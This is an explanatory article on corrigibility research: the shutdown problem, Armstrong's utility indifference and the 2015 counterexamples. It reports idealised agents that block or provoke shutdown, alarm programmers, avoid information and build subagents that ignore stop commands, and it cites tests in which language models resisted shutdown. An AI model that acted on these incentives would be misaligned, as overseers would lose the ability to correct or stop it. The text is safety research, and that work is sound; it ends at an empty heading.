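# Incentive fixes for AI that were later shown to fail: utility indifference, counterfactual oracles and impact penalties

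## The shutdown problem and why a fixed reward does not solve it

An AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When the goal gives the agent a reason to do something its makers do not want, such as disabling its own off switch, they can try to restrain the agent or rewrite the goal to remove that reason. AI safety researchers have proposed such rewrites since 2010. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's goal so that the agent expects the same value whether or not some event occurs, such as the press of a shutdown button. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns a score only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by steering its readers. An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world. Each proposal came with an argument and often a proof. For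 many of them, someone, sometimes the inventor, later found a case in which the bad incentive survived, moved elsewhere or was replaced by a new one.

Most of these results concern an idealised agent called an expected utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest total. An even chance of 20 or 0 has an expected utility of 10, so the agent prefers it to a certain 9. Saying that the agent has an incentive to bring something about means that doing so raises its expected utility, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or urges.

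### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, even though it has no survival instinct. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which someone unplugs it have very low utility. Preventing the unplugging therefore raises expected utility, so the robot does it. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell pointed out: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

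Alexander Turner and colleagues also proved formally that policies which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because the shutdown state leads only to itself and closes off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the further claim, that such policies gather resources at the expense of everyone else, was only a conjecture.

Philosophers dispute how far the argument reaches. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow holds that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards particular choices and guarantee none of them. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent may have several goals, which might include respect for human preferences, so survival could serve one goal and still be outweighed by the others. But Thorstad mainly disputes the step from shutdown resistance to existential catastrophe.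 The argument that a faulty agent may be hard to switch off needs only the weaker premise that resisting shutdown would serve many goals, including wrongly specified ones.

Tests on language models give some evidence that they resist shutdown, but it is hard to interpret. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from an unclear request. Nobody wrote down a utility function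 for these trained models, so the results neither confirm nor refute theorems about expected utility maximisers.

### The three-step model

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that does nothing meets the first two conditions, but meeting all three is difficult.

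The problem got its standard mathematical form from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The button is their small test case for that larger property, and they boil it down to three steps:

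1. The agent takes a first action. It might get on with its work, block the button, or build another machine.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second and last action, which may be to shut down.

The agent knows how likely a press is after each first action, and it chooses its first action based on what it predicts it would do at the third step.

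The model uses two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a shutdown button. U_S rewards shutting down. The paper assumes that somebody can write U_S but acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its heavy machinery. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function U that meets five requirements.

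1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build subagents (further agents or programs, including its own successor) only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

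### Payments that are too low or too high

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to switch between them. U_N scores outcomes if nobody presses the button, and U_S scores them if someone does. In the simplest case, U_S gives a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on.

This meets requirement 1 at any reward level, because adding a constant to the reward for every outcome in U_S leaves their ranking unchanged. After a press, an agent that gets 4 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on shuts down, and so does one that gets 15 and 11. The level matters when U_S shares a scale with U_N, because at the first step the agent compares futures that contain a press with futures that do not, and that comparison depends on the size of the reward.

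Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can also block the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either kind of meddling takes effort and reduces the value of continuing from 10 to 9. The expected utilities are then:

| First action | Payment of 4 | Payment of 10 | Payment of 15 |
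| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 7.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Block the button | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Provoke a press | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

At a payment of 4, the agent blocks the button, even though blocking lowers its score under U_N. At 15, it provokes a press. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. Their Theorem 1 shows that if an action lowers the agent's score under U_N and makes a press less likely, the agent will prefer that action when the payment is low enough, which in this example means below 7.75. Theorem 2 shows that if such an action makes a press more likely instead, the agent will prefer it when the payment is high enough, here above 10.25.

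The second failure can be dangerous even though the agent ends up switched off. Programmers press a shutdown button when they see something alarming, so an agent that cannot reach the button and would gain enough from a press could do harm in order to alarm them.

The agent leaves the button alone when the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, but only because blocking or provoking shutdown reduces its total reward by 1. If meddling reduces it by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the reduction approaches zero, the range narrows to exactly 10. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to meddle that sacrifice less reward, leaving the designer less room for error.

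Soares and colleagues reject the option of keeping the badly chosen reward and adding penalties for deception or for tampering with the button. The agent would still gain from avoiding a press, so it would have a reason to search for a method that the definition of "tampering" doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because the heating coil burns the bread. They would rather have an agent with no reason to search than one whose search they expect to fail.

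In the three-step model, the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press if the reward for being shut down exactly equals the most it could get from U_N without a press. But the prospects of an agent that acts for longer than three steps will change. If it wins a lottery and continuing is now worth 100, a reward of 10 is far too low, and the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If its plans collapse and continuing is worth only 2, the same reward gives it a reason to cause the press. Designers may not even be able to set the reward correctly at the start because, as the LessWrong wiki page *utility indifference* points out, they cannot foresee the best policies that the agent will find. Armstrong's 2010 construction deals with this by recalculating the reward from the agent's own expectations.

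Thornley's theorems suggest that the problem extends beyond expected utility maximisers. His first theorem covers any agent that meets six fairly weak conditions, including that it looks one step ahead and does not mind tampering as such. If such an agent prefers the outcome without a press, it will try to prevent one, and if it prefers the outcome with a press, it will try to cause one. His second theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can make from 0 to 5 discoveries in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life with a long life. If the agent can rank any two options, counting ties, and ranks them consistently, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs, because one extra fact on either side breaks a tie, much as the lottery win does.

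### Conditional expectation and causal intervention

To make the shutdown reward follow the agent's prospects, designers have to estimate what the agent would get if nobody pressed the button. "If nobody pressed" can mean two things, which are easiest to tell apart using the example of a barometer.

Low air pressure makes a barometer read low and also brings storms. Suppose the pressure is low on one day in five, the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and a storm follows on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. A low reading then means a 90% chance of a storm. Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand because a coin landed heads. The low reading no longer gives any information about the pressure, so the chance of a storm stays at 26%, its average over all days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the correlation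 between needle and storm disappears when something independent of the pressure sets the needle.

The 0.9 figure is a conditional probability, calculated only from the cases in which the needle is low, whatever made it low. Similarly, a conditional expectation is the average value among the cases in which an event happens. The 26% figure comes from a causal intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as overriding its normal causes while leaving every other causal process unchanged.

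A shutdown button resembles the barometer because programmers press it in response to how the project is going. Suppose a project is equally likely to go well, which is worth 16, or badly, which is worth 4, and the programmers press the button exactly when it goes badly. The average value in cases without a press is 16. If a random fault jams the button so that it can't be pressed however the project goes, the average is 10. A designer who bases the reward on the average of 16 rewards the agent as though its projects never went badly. Soares and colleagues found that an agent could exploit this by arranging which cases end in a press.

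### What counts as a break

A scheme is broken if an agent that follows it exactly gets its highest expected utility from the behaviour the scheme was meant to remove, or from something as bad. Failures caused by programming errors or irrational agents do not count. The fixed reward is broken in this sense, because the table shows what happens when the scheme works as written. One realistic case is enough to break a scheme, because the aim was to remove the incentive, and a capable agent would look for a case where it remains. Since this definition concerns an idealised agent, it cannot be used to predict how often a trained system would misbehave.

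A proof can be sound and still answer a narrower question than the one people cared about. Theorem 4 of *Corrigibility* is an example. It shows that, under a version of utility indifference, the agent will not give up any value, as measured by U_N, merely to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. The paper notes that this does not satisfy requirements 2 and 3, though it may seem to. The agent can still influence the circumstances in which the button is pressed, and the paper's counterexample uses that freedom.

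*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) also distinguishes its question from that of earlier work on interrupting agents as they learn. The earlier work establishes conditions under which a learner still arrives at the best policy for its reward, as if it had never been interrupted. The 2016 paper examines when the best policy lets a human switch the agent off. A proof that interruptions do not spoil learning can be correct without answering this question.

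## Utility indifference as proposed in 2010

*Utility indifference*, a five-page technical report by Stuart Armstrong for the Future of Humanity Institute, sets out his way of deriving the reward from the agent's own expectations. In its opening scenario, someone has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people, which Armstrong calls defecting. Before defecting, a capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, taking control of them would be wasted effort. It would probably leave them alone even if it did defect, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

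The scheme uses one utility function, u, and relies on the explosives to stop the AI rather than asking it to shut itself down. Armstrong assumes that nobody understands u well enough to say how much defecting is worth to the AI, since anyone who did could lower that value. The wiki page *utility indifference* credits him with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though it says he posed the problem without solving it. The formula it attributes to him adjusts between a normal utility function and a shutdown one, whereas his report adjusts only u.

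### The detonator in numbers

Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a small model of the scenario. The AI can cooperate, defect after taking control of the observer, or defect and leave the observer alone. Taking control of the observer is extra work, so it raises the chance that defection fails for reasons unrelated to the explosives from 1% to 2%. The observer's button triggers a quantum measurement, X, which gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The explosives go off only if X = 1.

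In this example, successful defection is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 50, and failure or an explosion 0, and p is 99%. The second column of the table gives the expected utilities. The third gives them if an explosion is instead worth as much as the success it prevented.

| Choice | Explosion worth 0 | Explosion worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Take control of the observer, then defect | 98 | 98 |
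| Defect and leave the observer alone | 0.99 | 99 |

The AI takes control of the observer under its original utilities but not under the adjusted ones, under which the observer blows up the AI about 98% of the time.

After the adjustment, the explosives can still stop the AI but no longer deter it. If the AI had no way of reaching the observer, the original utilities would make it cooperate, because cooperating is worth 50 and defecting 0.99. The adjusted utilities make it defect, because defecting is then worth 99. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Utility Indifference (2010) by FHI researcher*, Armstrong accepted that the deterrent is lost and suggested adding a second, independent set of explosives to which the AI is not indifferent.

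Armstrong includes the quantum measurement, even though it gives the AI a 1% chance of surviving, so that the AI can be instructed to value X = 1 as if it were X = 0. This instruction is easy to make precise, provided that both results are possible. Telling the AI to act as if there were no explosives is hard to make precise, because it is unclear which world without an explosion corresponds to a given world with one.

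### The construction and its proof

A "world" is one complete way that things could go, and u gives each world a number. X takes place in only some worlds. Armstrong groups those worlds so that two are in the same group exactly when their histories are identical up to X. Each group E divides into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the probability-weighted average utilities of these two parts.

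The new utility function, v, follows three rules:

- If X never takes place in a world, v equals u.
- If the world is in E0, v equals u.
- If the world is in E1, v equals u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The average of v is the same in E1 as in E0 (Proposition 2.2). The average of u in E1 is U(E1), so subtracting U(E1) from the utility of every world in E1 brings the average to zero, and adding U(E0) then brings it to U(E0). The worlds in E0 keep their old utilities, so their average is also U(E0).

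Suppose U(E1) is 2 and U(E0) is 8. Under u, the agent expects 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 if the chance of X = 1 is 0.1, but only 2.6 if the chance is 0.9. It would therefore give up as much as 4.8 in utility to keep the chance at 0.1. Under v, both averages are 8, so the agent expects 8 at either probability and would give up nothing. The agent can still prefer some outcomes of an explosion to others. If E1 consists of two equally likely worlds worth 0 and 4, the correction adds 6 to each, and the agent prefers the world now worth 10 to the one now worth 6.

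Theorem 2.3 extends the result to an agent that learns over time. Before X, an agent that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1. New information may rule out a whole history, but it cannot rule out E1 while leaving E0, because the two are identical until X happens. The averages therefore stay equal in every history that remains possible.

Under v, the agent behaves as though it were certain that X = 0, even though it knows that the explosives may go off. A reader of the post suggested producing the same behaviour by making the agent assign a probability of zero to every world with X = 1. Armstrong objected that the agent would then believe something false and, if X = 1 did occur, would know that it had seen an impossible event. It would also still prefer X = 0, so it might try to correct its beliefs.

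But the agent also has no reason to prepare for an explosion. Suppose an action raises U(E0) from 8 to 8.1 and lowers U(E1) from 2 to −1000. The agent takes it, even if X = 1 is almost certain, because v replaces the average of −1000 with 8.1. One reader pointed out that such an AI should never run an unstable nuclear reactor, because pressing the button would become too dangerous. Armstrong agreed and called the scheme "nothing like a complete solution". He expected it to be more useful for other purposes, such as making a question-answering system indifferent to the effects of its answers.

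### One correction for each history

Armstrong's first version made a single correction for all histories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this approach. An example with four equally likely worlds is enough to show it.

| World | Original utility | Single correction | Correction for each history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First history, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First history, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
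| Second history, X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second history, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The single correction makes both averages 1, so the agent starts out indifferent. If it then learns it is in the first history, it expects 2 from X = 0 and 1 from X = 1, so it has a reason to prevent X = 1. Correcting each history separately removes that reason.

Designers could instead keep the single correction and recalculate it whenever new information arrives. Armstrong rejected this option because a utility function that changes in response to predictable inputs leaves the agent open to a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. A self-improving agent would have an incentive to remove this weakness. The agent might also avoid information that would change its utility function in a way that scored badly under its current one. By contrast, v is a fixed function that contains the correction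 for every possible history.

Several readers worried that an indifferent AI might blow itself up, or taunt people into blowing it up, whenever its real task proved difficult. Separate corrections also address this worry, because they make an explosion worth only what the AI would have got by surviving in the same history. An AI whose plans have failed therefore gains nothing by blowing itself up instead of carrying on.

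### What the correction leaves out

The second and third rules apply only to worlds in which X happens. An agent that maximises v is indifferent to the result of the measurement, but it may care whether anyone triggers the measurement. In the detonator example, the AI leaves the observer alone because a failed detonation does the AI no harm. If an observer whose button fails would instead call for help, raising the AI's risk of failure from 1% to 5%, then leaving the observer alone is worth 95 and taking control is still worth 98, so the AI takes control.

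A reader of the post made a similar objection, that people could stop an AI in other ways, such as cutting its power, so the AI would avoid alarming the observer and appear cooperative until it could survive anything people might do. Armstrong replied that the explosives might still make some difference, because the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people time to react.

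*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related gap in what it calls a very naive interpretation of the scheme. In this version, a human can press a button when the AI reaches a certain state, and the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects once it has reached that state. The AI may still gain by taking a route that avoids the state.

A further difficulty is that an agent that can rewrite itself may replace v. Armstrong treats the correction as a filter that turns u into v. Applying the filter to v changes nothing, because the two averages in each history are already equal. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to X. He says it "feels evident" that the agent would replace v only with another function of this kind, unless it had a reason not to, such as a threat to destroy AIs that have the filter.

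But he warned that this was an assumption. For instance, the agent might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens. The filter doesn't apply to those worlds, so the new function would pass the test and still defeat the purpose.

Armstrong also expected an indifferent AI to build indifferent successors, since it would have no reason to want them to care about something it did not care about itself. *Human Control* (2023), however, argues that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a possible shutdown instruction, so they may build subagents that would disobey one.

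Even without self-improvement, someone has to sort the possible worlds into groups. Armstrong doubted that humans could do this and thought the AI would do it much better, but he acknowledged that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous. Some readers also questioned whether an AI would have a separate utility function that a filter could be attached to. He replied that the filter would work with access to u, even without any understanding of it.

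### What kind of event X must be

The formal definition allows X to be any event with two possible results, and the report's examples include a coin toss and the future value of the stock market. For implementation, the report more narrowly recommends a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

The probability of X = 1 should stay constant. The formula breaks down if the agent discovers before X that X = 0 is impossible. U(E0) is the total probability-weighted utility of the worlds in E0 divided by their total probability. If E0 has no probability left, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and what the agent does next depends on its programming.

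A challenge in the comments on Armstrong's post shows why the choice of event matters. A lottery ticket has a 99% chance of losing (worth −1) and a 1% chance of winning (worth 99), so its expected value is 0. The buyer is indifferent to whether anyone tries to kill him before midnight. He builds a machine that will try to kill him if the ticket loses, then stops observing the world.

The post, unlike the report, groups worlds by what the agent can observe before X. The buyer observes nothing, so winning and losing tickets fall into the same group. If the machine works reliably, he escapes an attempt on his life only when he has won, so the average in those cases is 99. The correction makes being killed worth 99 too. Buying the ticket and building the machine therefore appears to be worth 99, although his chance of winning is still 1%.

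Armstrong replied that X is a quantum measurement inside the detonator, and that the lottery draw is over before that measurement happens. A losing ticket has therefore already lost, whichever result the measurement gives. Dying after a loss is worth −1, the same as surviving after a loss, so the trick gains nothing. The reader withdrew the objection and said that part of his confusion came from how the post defined the groups.

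An independent X would have defeated the trick even with the post's coarser groups. If the measurement has the same odds after a win as after a loss, 1% of the X = 0 cases contain a winning ticket, the same share as in all cases. Their average is 0, and so is the value of buying the ticket. Lemma 3.1 of *Utility indifference* proves more generally that when X is independent of everything before it, the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 remain equal after merging any number of histories. An AI can therefore start with rough groups and refine them later without invalidating its earlier calculations. People who have only a crude version of the AI's utility function can also use the equality to check that the filter still works.

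In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent's first action affects the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so the press is not independent of what came before. If X is the programmers' decision, grouping worlds by their complete history up to the press can fail, because that history includes everything the programmers have seen and thought, which may already settle what they will do. If it settles that they will press, the group contains no worlds without a press, and U(E0) is zero divided by zero. Grouping worlds only by what the agent has done and observed avoids that problem, but the average for the cases without a press is then too high, like the lottery buyer's 99.

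## The 2015 counterexamples: managing the news and unsafe subagents

Soares and colleagues use even broader groups. In their version of utility indifference, the correction depends only on the agent's first action, so it lumps together every world that could follow from that action. If nobody presses the button, U_N scores the outcome. If somebody does, the score is U_S + f(a1), where a1 is the first action and f is the compensation term:

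f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

E is a probability-weighted average, the bar means "among the cases in which", and the semicolon introduces the action the agent has taken. The first term is therefore the average of U_N among the cases without a press, and the second is the average of U_S among the cases with a press.

### What the bonus and the penalty achieve

Soares and colleagues call the first term a bonus and the second a penalty. The bonus compensates the agent for what it loses when the button is pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The penalty subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S, so it has no reason to cause a press even if it could score highly on U_S.

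In the earlier example with fixed values, continuing to work was worth 10, or 9 if the agent had meddled with the button. If the agent leaves the button alone and U_S is 4 after a press, then f is 10 − 4 = 6, and the agent gets 4 + 6 = 10. If U_S is 15, f is −5, and the agent still gets 10. The same calculation gives 9 for either blocking the button or provoking a press. The agent therefore leaves the button alone whatever the value of U_S, and would do so even if meddling reduced its utility by only 0.001.

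A designer can calculate f by first working out the agent's last step from U_S alone. This resolves an apparent circularity in the definition, since f depends on the last step, which depends on U, which contains f. The first action has already fixed f by the time the agent reaches the last step, so f adds the same amount to every option the agent still has and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

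Theorem 3 follows directly. After a press, the agent chooses exactly as an agent that maximises U_S would, so it shuts down and meets requirement 1.

For Theorem 4, let v_N(a1) be the average of U_N over the cases without a press. U equals U_N in those cases, so its average there is v_N(a1). In the cases with a press, the penalty cancels the average of U_S and the bonus replaces it with v_N(a1). The overall average of U is therefore v_N(a1) whatever the chance of a press, so the agent chooses its first action, a1, to maximize v_N(a1).

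Theorem 5 restates this as a description of behaviour. Until it observes whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press it. If nobody does, it continues to act like a U_N maximiser. As in the 2010 version, the agent doesn't hold the false belief.

In the analysis of fixed rewards, v_N was the value of the single case in which nobody presses the button. In Theorem 4 it is an average over many cases, and the agent's first action can change which cases the average includes.

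### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how an agent could take advantage of this. U_N gives 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the coin doesn't affect whether anyone presses the button. Half of the cases without a press are heads and half are tails, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, every toss that lands tails ends in a press. The cases without a press are then all heads, so building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds it.

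The coin still lands tails half the time. What the arm changes is how much the agent gets when that happens. If U_S gives 0 for shutting down, the scores are:

| First action | Score on heads | Score on tails | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, paid as compensation after the press | 10 |

This violates requirement 3, because the agent causes its own button to be pressed. It is consistent with Theorem 4, which shows only that the agent won't give up utility to change how often a press happens. The agent will give up utility to make presses coincide with tails. An arm that pressed the button on half of all tosses, regardless of how they landed, would be worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent wouldn't build it if doing so used up any utility.

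It will give up a lot to get them. Suppose building the arm uses up materials, so that heads is then worth only 6. The agent scores the arm at 6 and still prefers it to watching. But the average of U_N over all tosses is now 3, compared with 5 for watching. So the agent also does its ordinary job badly, which is presumably why Soares and colleagues say that the formula meets requirement 5 only in an undesirable way.

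The reverse case violates requirement 2. Suppose an arm already exists that presses the button when the coin lands heads. With that arm in place, the cases without a press are all tails, and the agent expects 0. If it removes the arm, it expects 5, so it removes a mechanism that would have switched it off after good news.

A coin and a mechanical arm are harmless, but people can take the arm's place. If U_N contains mistakes, an outcome it scores very highly may alarm the programmers. If they would respond by pressing the button, the agent has an incentive to alter them so that they don't.

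The agent can also get people to press the button after bad news. If it can't reach the button, it may commit in advance to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press it in those cases. The damage doesn't lower the agent's expected utility as long as a press always follows, because U_N doesn't count in cases with a press and the compensation term cancels any loss under U_S. This agent has a reason to alarm its programmers whatever the value of U_S, whereas an agent with a fixed reward had one only if the reward was too high.

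### Very unlikely outcomes

The same trick works for outcomes far less likely than heads, as in the lottery challenge to Armstrong's 2010 post. Suppose an agent spends assets worth 10 on a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the plan at 1,000, although 999,999 times out of a million it loses everything and is switched off.

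The agent acts as though it could make a win happen by arranging to be switched off if it loses. Researchers call this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) uses a lottery to show exactly what goes wrong. People will later choose whether an AI maximises u or v, and they are equally likely to choose either if the AI leaves them alone. The AI holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. If the ticket loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

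When people choose v, one form of indifference gives the AI a reward equal to the average value of u in the cases where people choose u. If people choose freely, that average is 0.1, so the AI expects 0.1. If the AI instead forces them to choose u when the ticket wins and v when it loses, u is worth 1 in every case where they choose it, so the AI expects 1.

Another form of indifference scores every action as though each choice still had a 50% chance. It has the same weakness. The AI expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it manipulates the choice, and only 0.325 if it doesn't.

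Armstrong argued that the end result of the manipulation is not objectionable in itself. A useful action could make u worth 1 and v worth 0.5 for certain, while an unrelated process reduced the chance of people choosing u to 10%. The chance of each choice, and the average value of each goal in the cases where people choose it, would then be the same as after the manipulation. But here the AI would have achieved something real, and designers would want it to be indifferent to the unrelated change.

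The manipulation differs from the innocent change in how it moves the probability. It makes people choose v in the 45% of cases where they would have chosen u after a losing ticket, and u in the 5% where they would have chosen v after a winning ticket. A formula that uses only the final probabilities and averages can't distinguish the two.

In a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a reader called this an incentive to "gerrymander" probability. The arm changes which tosses count as cases without a press but doesn't change the coin, just as a politician who redraws electoral districts changes which voters are counted together without changing anyone's vote.

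*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem in agents that learn their values from people. In one example, an agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and considers each equally likely to be right. It can produce three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it never asks which is right, it produces three of the easier option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose it foresees that people would answer that the harder option is right. Asking would then lead it to produce one of that option, for an expected utility of only 1, so it avoids asking.

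Asking wouldn't have changed the expected probability that cakes are right, which is one half either way. It would only have correlated which option is right with which is hard. Armstrong therefore concluded that keeping the overall probabilities steady isn't enough to stop an agent from manipulating what it learns. The probabilities must also stay steady given any further fact, such as which option is easy.

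### Lewis's phrase and where it fits

Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, an account of rational choice that recommends the act giving the best news about the world. Its rival, causal decision theory, recommends the act that one expects to do most to improve the world, as Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*.

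Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for liquorice. Refusing liquorice is a sign of not having the gene, but it doesn't remove the gene. A causal decision theorist who likes liquorice therefore eats it, while evidential decision theory, on a simple reading, recommends refusing it. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm similarly guarantees that an unpressed button is good news without making heads more likely.

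Philosophers still dispute Lewis's charge. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They point out that someone who wants to know how much utility an act would bring needs to consider only the worlds in which they perform it. The conditional probability of a fact, given the act, is how likely the fact is in those worlds.

But this defence doesn't apply to the indifferent agent. A person who assumes they will perform an act can make the assumption true by performing it, whereas the indifferent agent assumes its button will stay unpressed while it arranges for something to press it. In the lottery example, this assumption is false 999,999 times out of a million. So someone can accept evidential decision theory and still reject the 2015 formula.

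In a later survey of such schemes, *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong used "evidential" for those that fix the probability of a press and ignore the agent's influence on it. He noted that an agent under such a scheme will make an event less likely if doing so makes the event much more rewarding, because its calculation leaves out the drop in probability.

Lewis also accused evidential decision theory of commending the ostrich as rational. The comparison applies almost literally to an indifferent agent that acts over many steps. Soares and colleagues note that such an agent needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. These corrections seem to solve the problem of the coin and the arm, because if the agent sees tails before the arm moves, the correction for that history averages only over cases in which the coin landed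 tails.

But the agent can do better by choosing not to look at the coin. Suppose the arm fails in one of every hundred cases where the coin lands tails, which leaves some tails cases without a press to average over. If the agent looks at the coin first, its compensation after tails matches the value of those cases, which is 0, and the plan is worth 5. If it looks away until the arm has acted, a single correction covers both heads and tails. Nearly all the cases without a press are heads, so their average value is about 9.9, and the plan is worth the same.

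Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning, in place of conditional expectation, might repair the fault, and left the idea for later work.

### Machinery that ignores the button

In the second counterexample, an agent is about to start a construction project and has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It can write software that brings the machinery to a safe halt when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out and save a little time.

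Suppose that saving the time is worth 0.01 under U_N, and that U_S gives 5 if everything halts safely after a press and −1,000 if the machinery keeps running.

| Software | Average U_N without a press | Average U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halts on command | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves the feature out because it calculates that doing so gains it 0.01, even if someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running. Theorem 6 gives the general result that if one first action is better than another under U_N by any amount, the agent prefers it, no matter how much worse that action is under U_S after a press.

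A harsher U_S would not help. If the designer changes −1,000 to −1,000,000, the compensation rises by the same amount and the total is still 10.01. The agent is like a homeowner who gains nothing by paying for a smoke alarm because insurance covers every loss in full.

Theorem 3 still holds here. After a press, the agent takes the remaining option that scores highest under U_S. It would stop the machinery if it could, but it can't stop what it built before the press.

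The agent would be indifferent between software with and without a shutdown feature if both versions were equally good under U_N. In practice, though, the feature takes time and computing power to build, so the agent will leave it out to save even the slightest effort. It faces similar choices whenever it acquires hardware, starts a new process or rewrites its own code. It therefore fails requirement 4 completely.

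Replacing the programmers with a random device that the agent can't influence would prevent the trick with the arm, but it wouldn't change any number in the table. Soares and colleagues considered the subagent failure harder to repair, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique.

They also traced it to a conflict between two of their requirements. Under requirement 5, the agent must maximise U_N in all other respects, which the formula implements by making it act exactly like a U_N maximiser until it observes a press. But a U_N maximiser that expects no press would take the extra 0.01. An agent that turns it down to keep the machinery stoppable, as requirement 4 demands, is therefore not acting exactly like a U_N maximiser.

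To resolve the conflict, designers would have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If they set no limit, the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Setting a limit requires a rate of exchange between U_N and shutdown safety, which the five requirements don't specify.

Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S in this form could meet all their requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. One of them, Benja Fallenstein, then asked whether a more complicated, non-linear combination would do better. According to *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), the question was not quite well-formed.

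### Whose scheme broke

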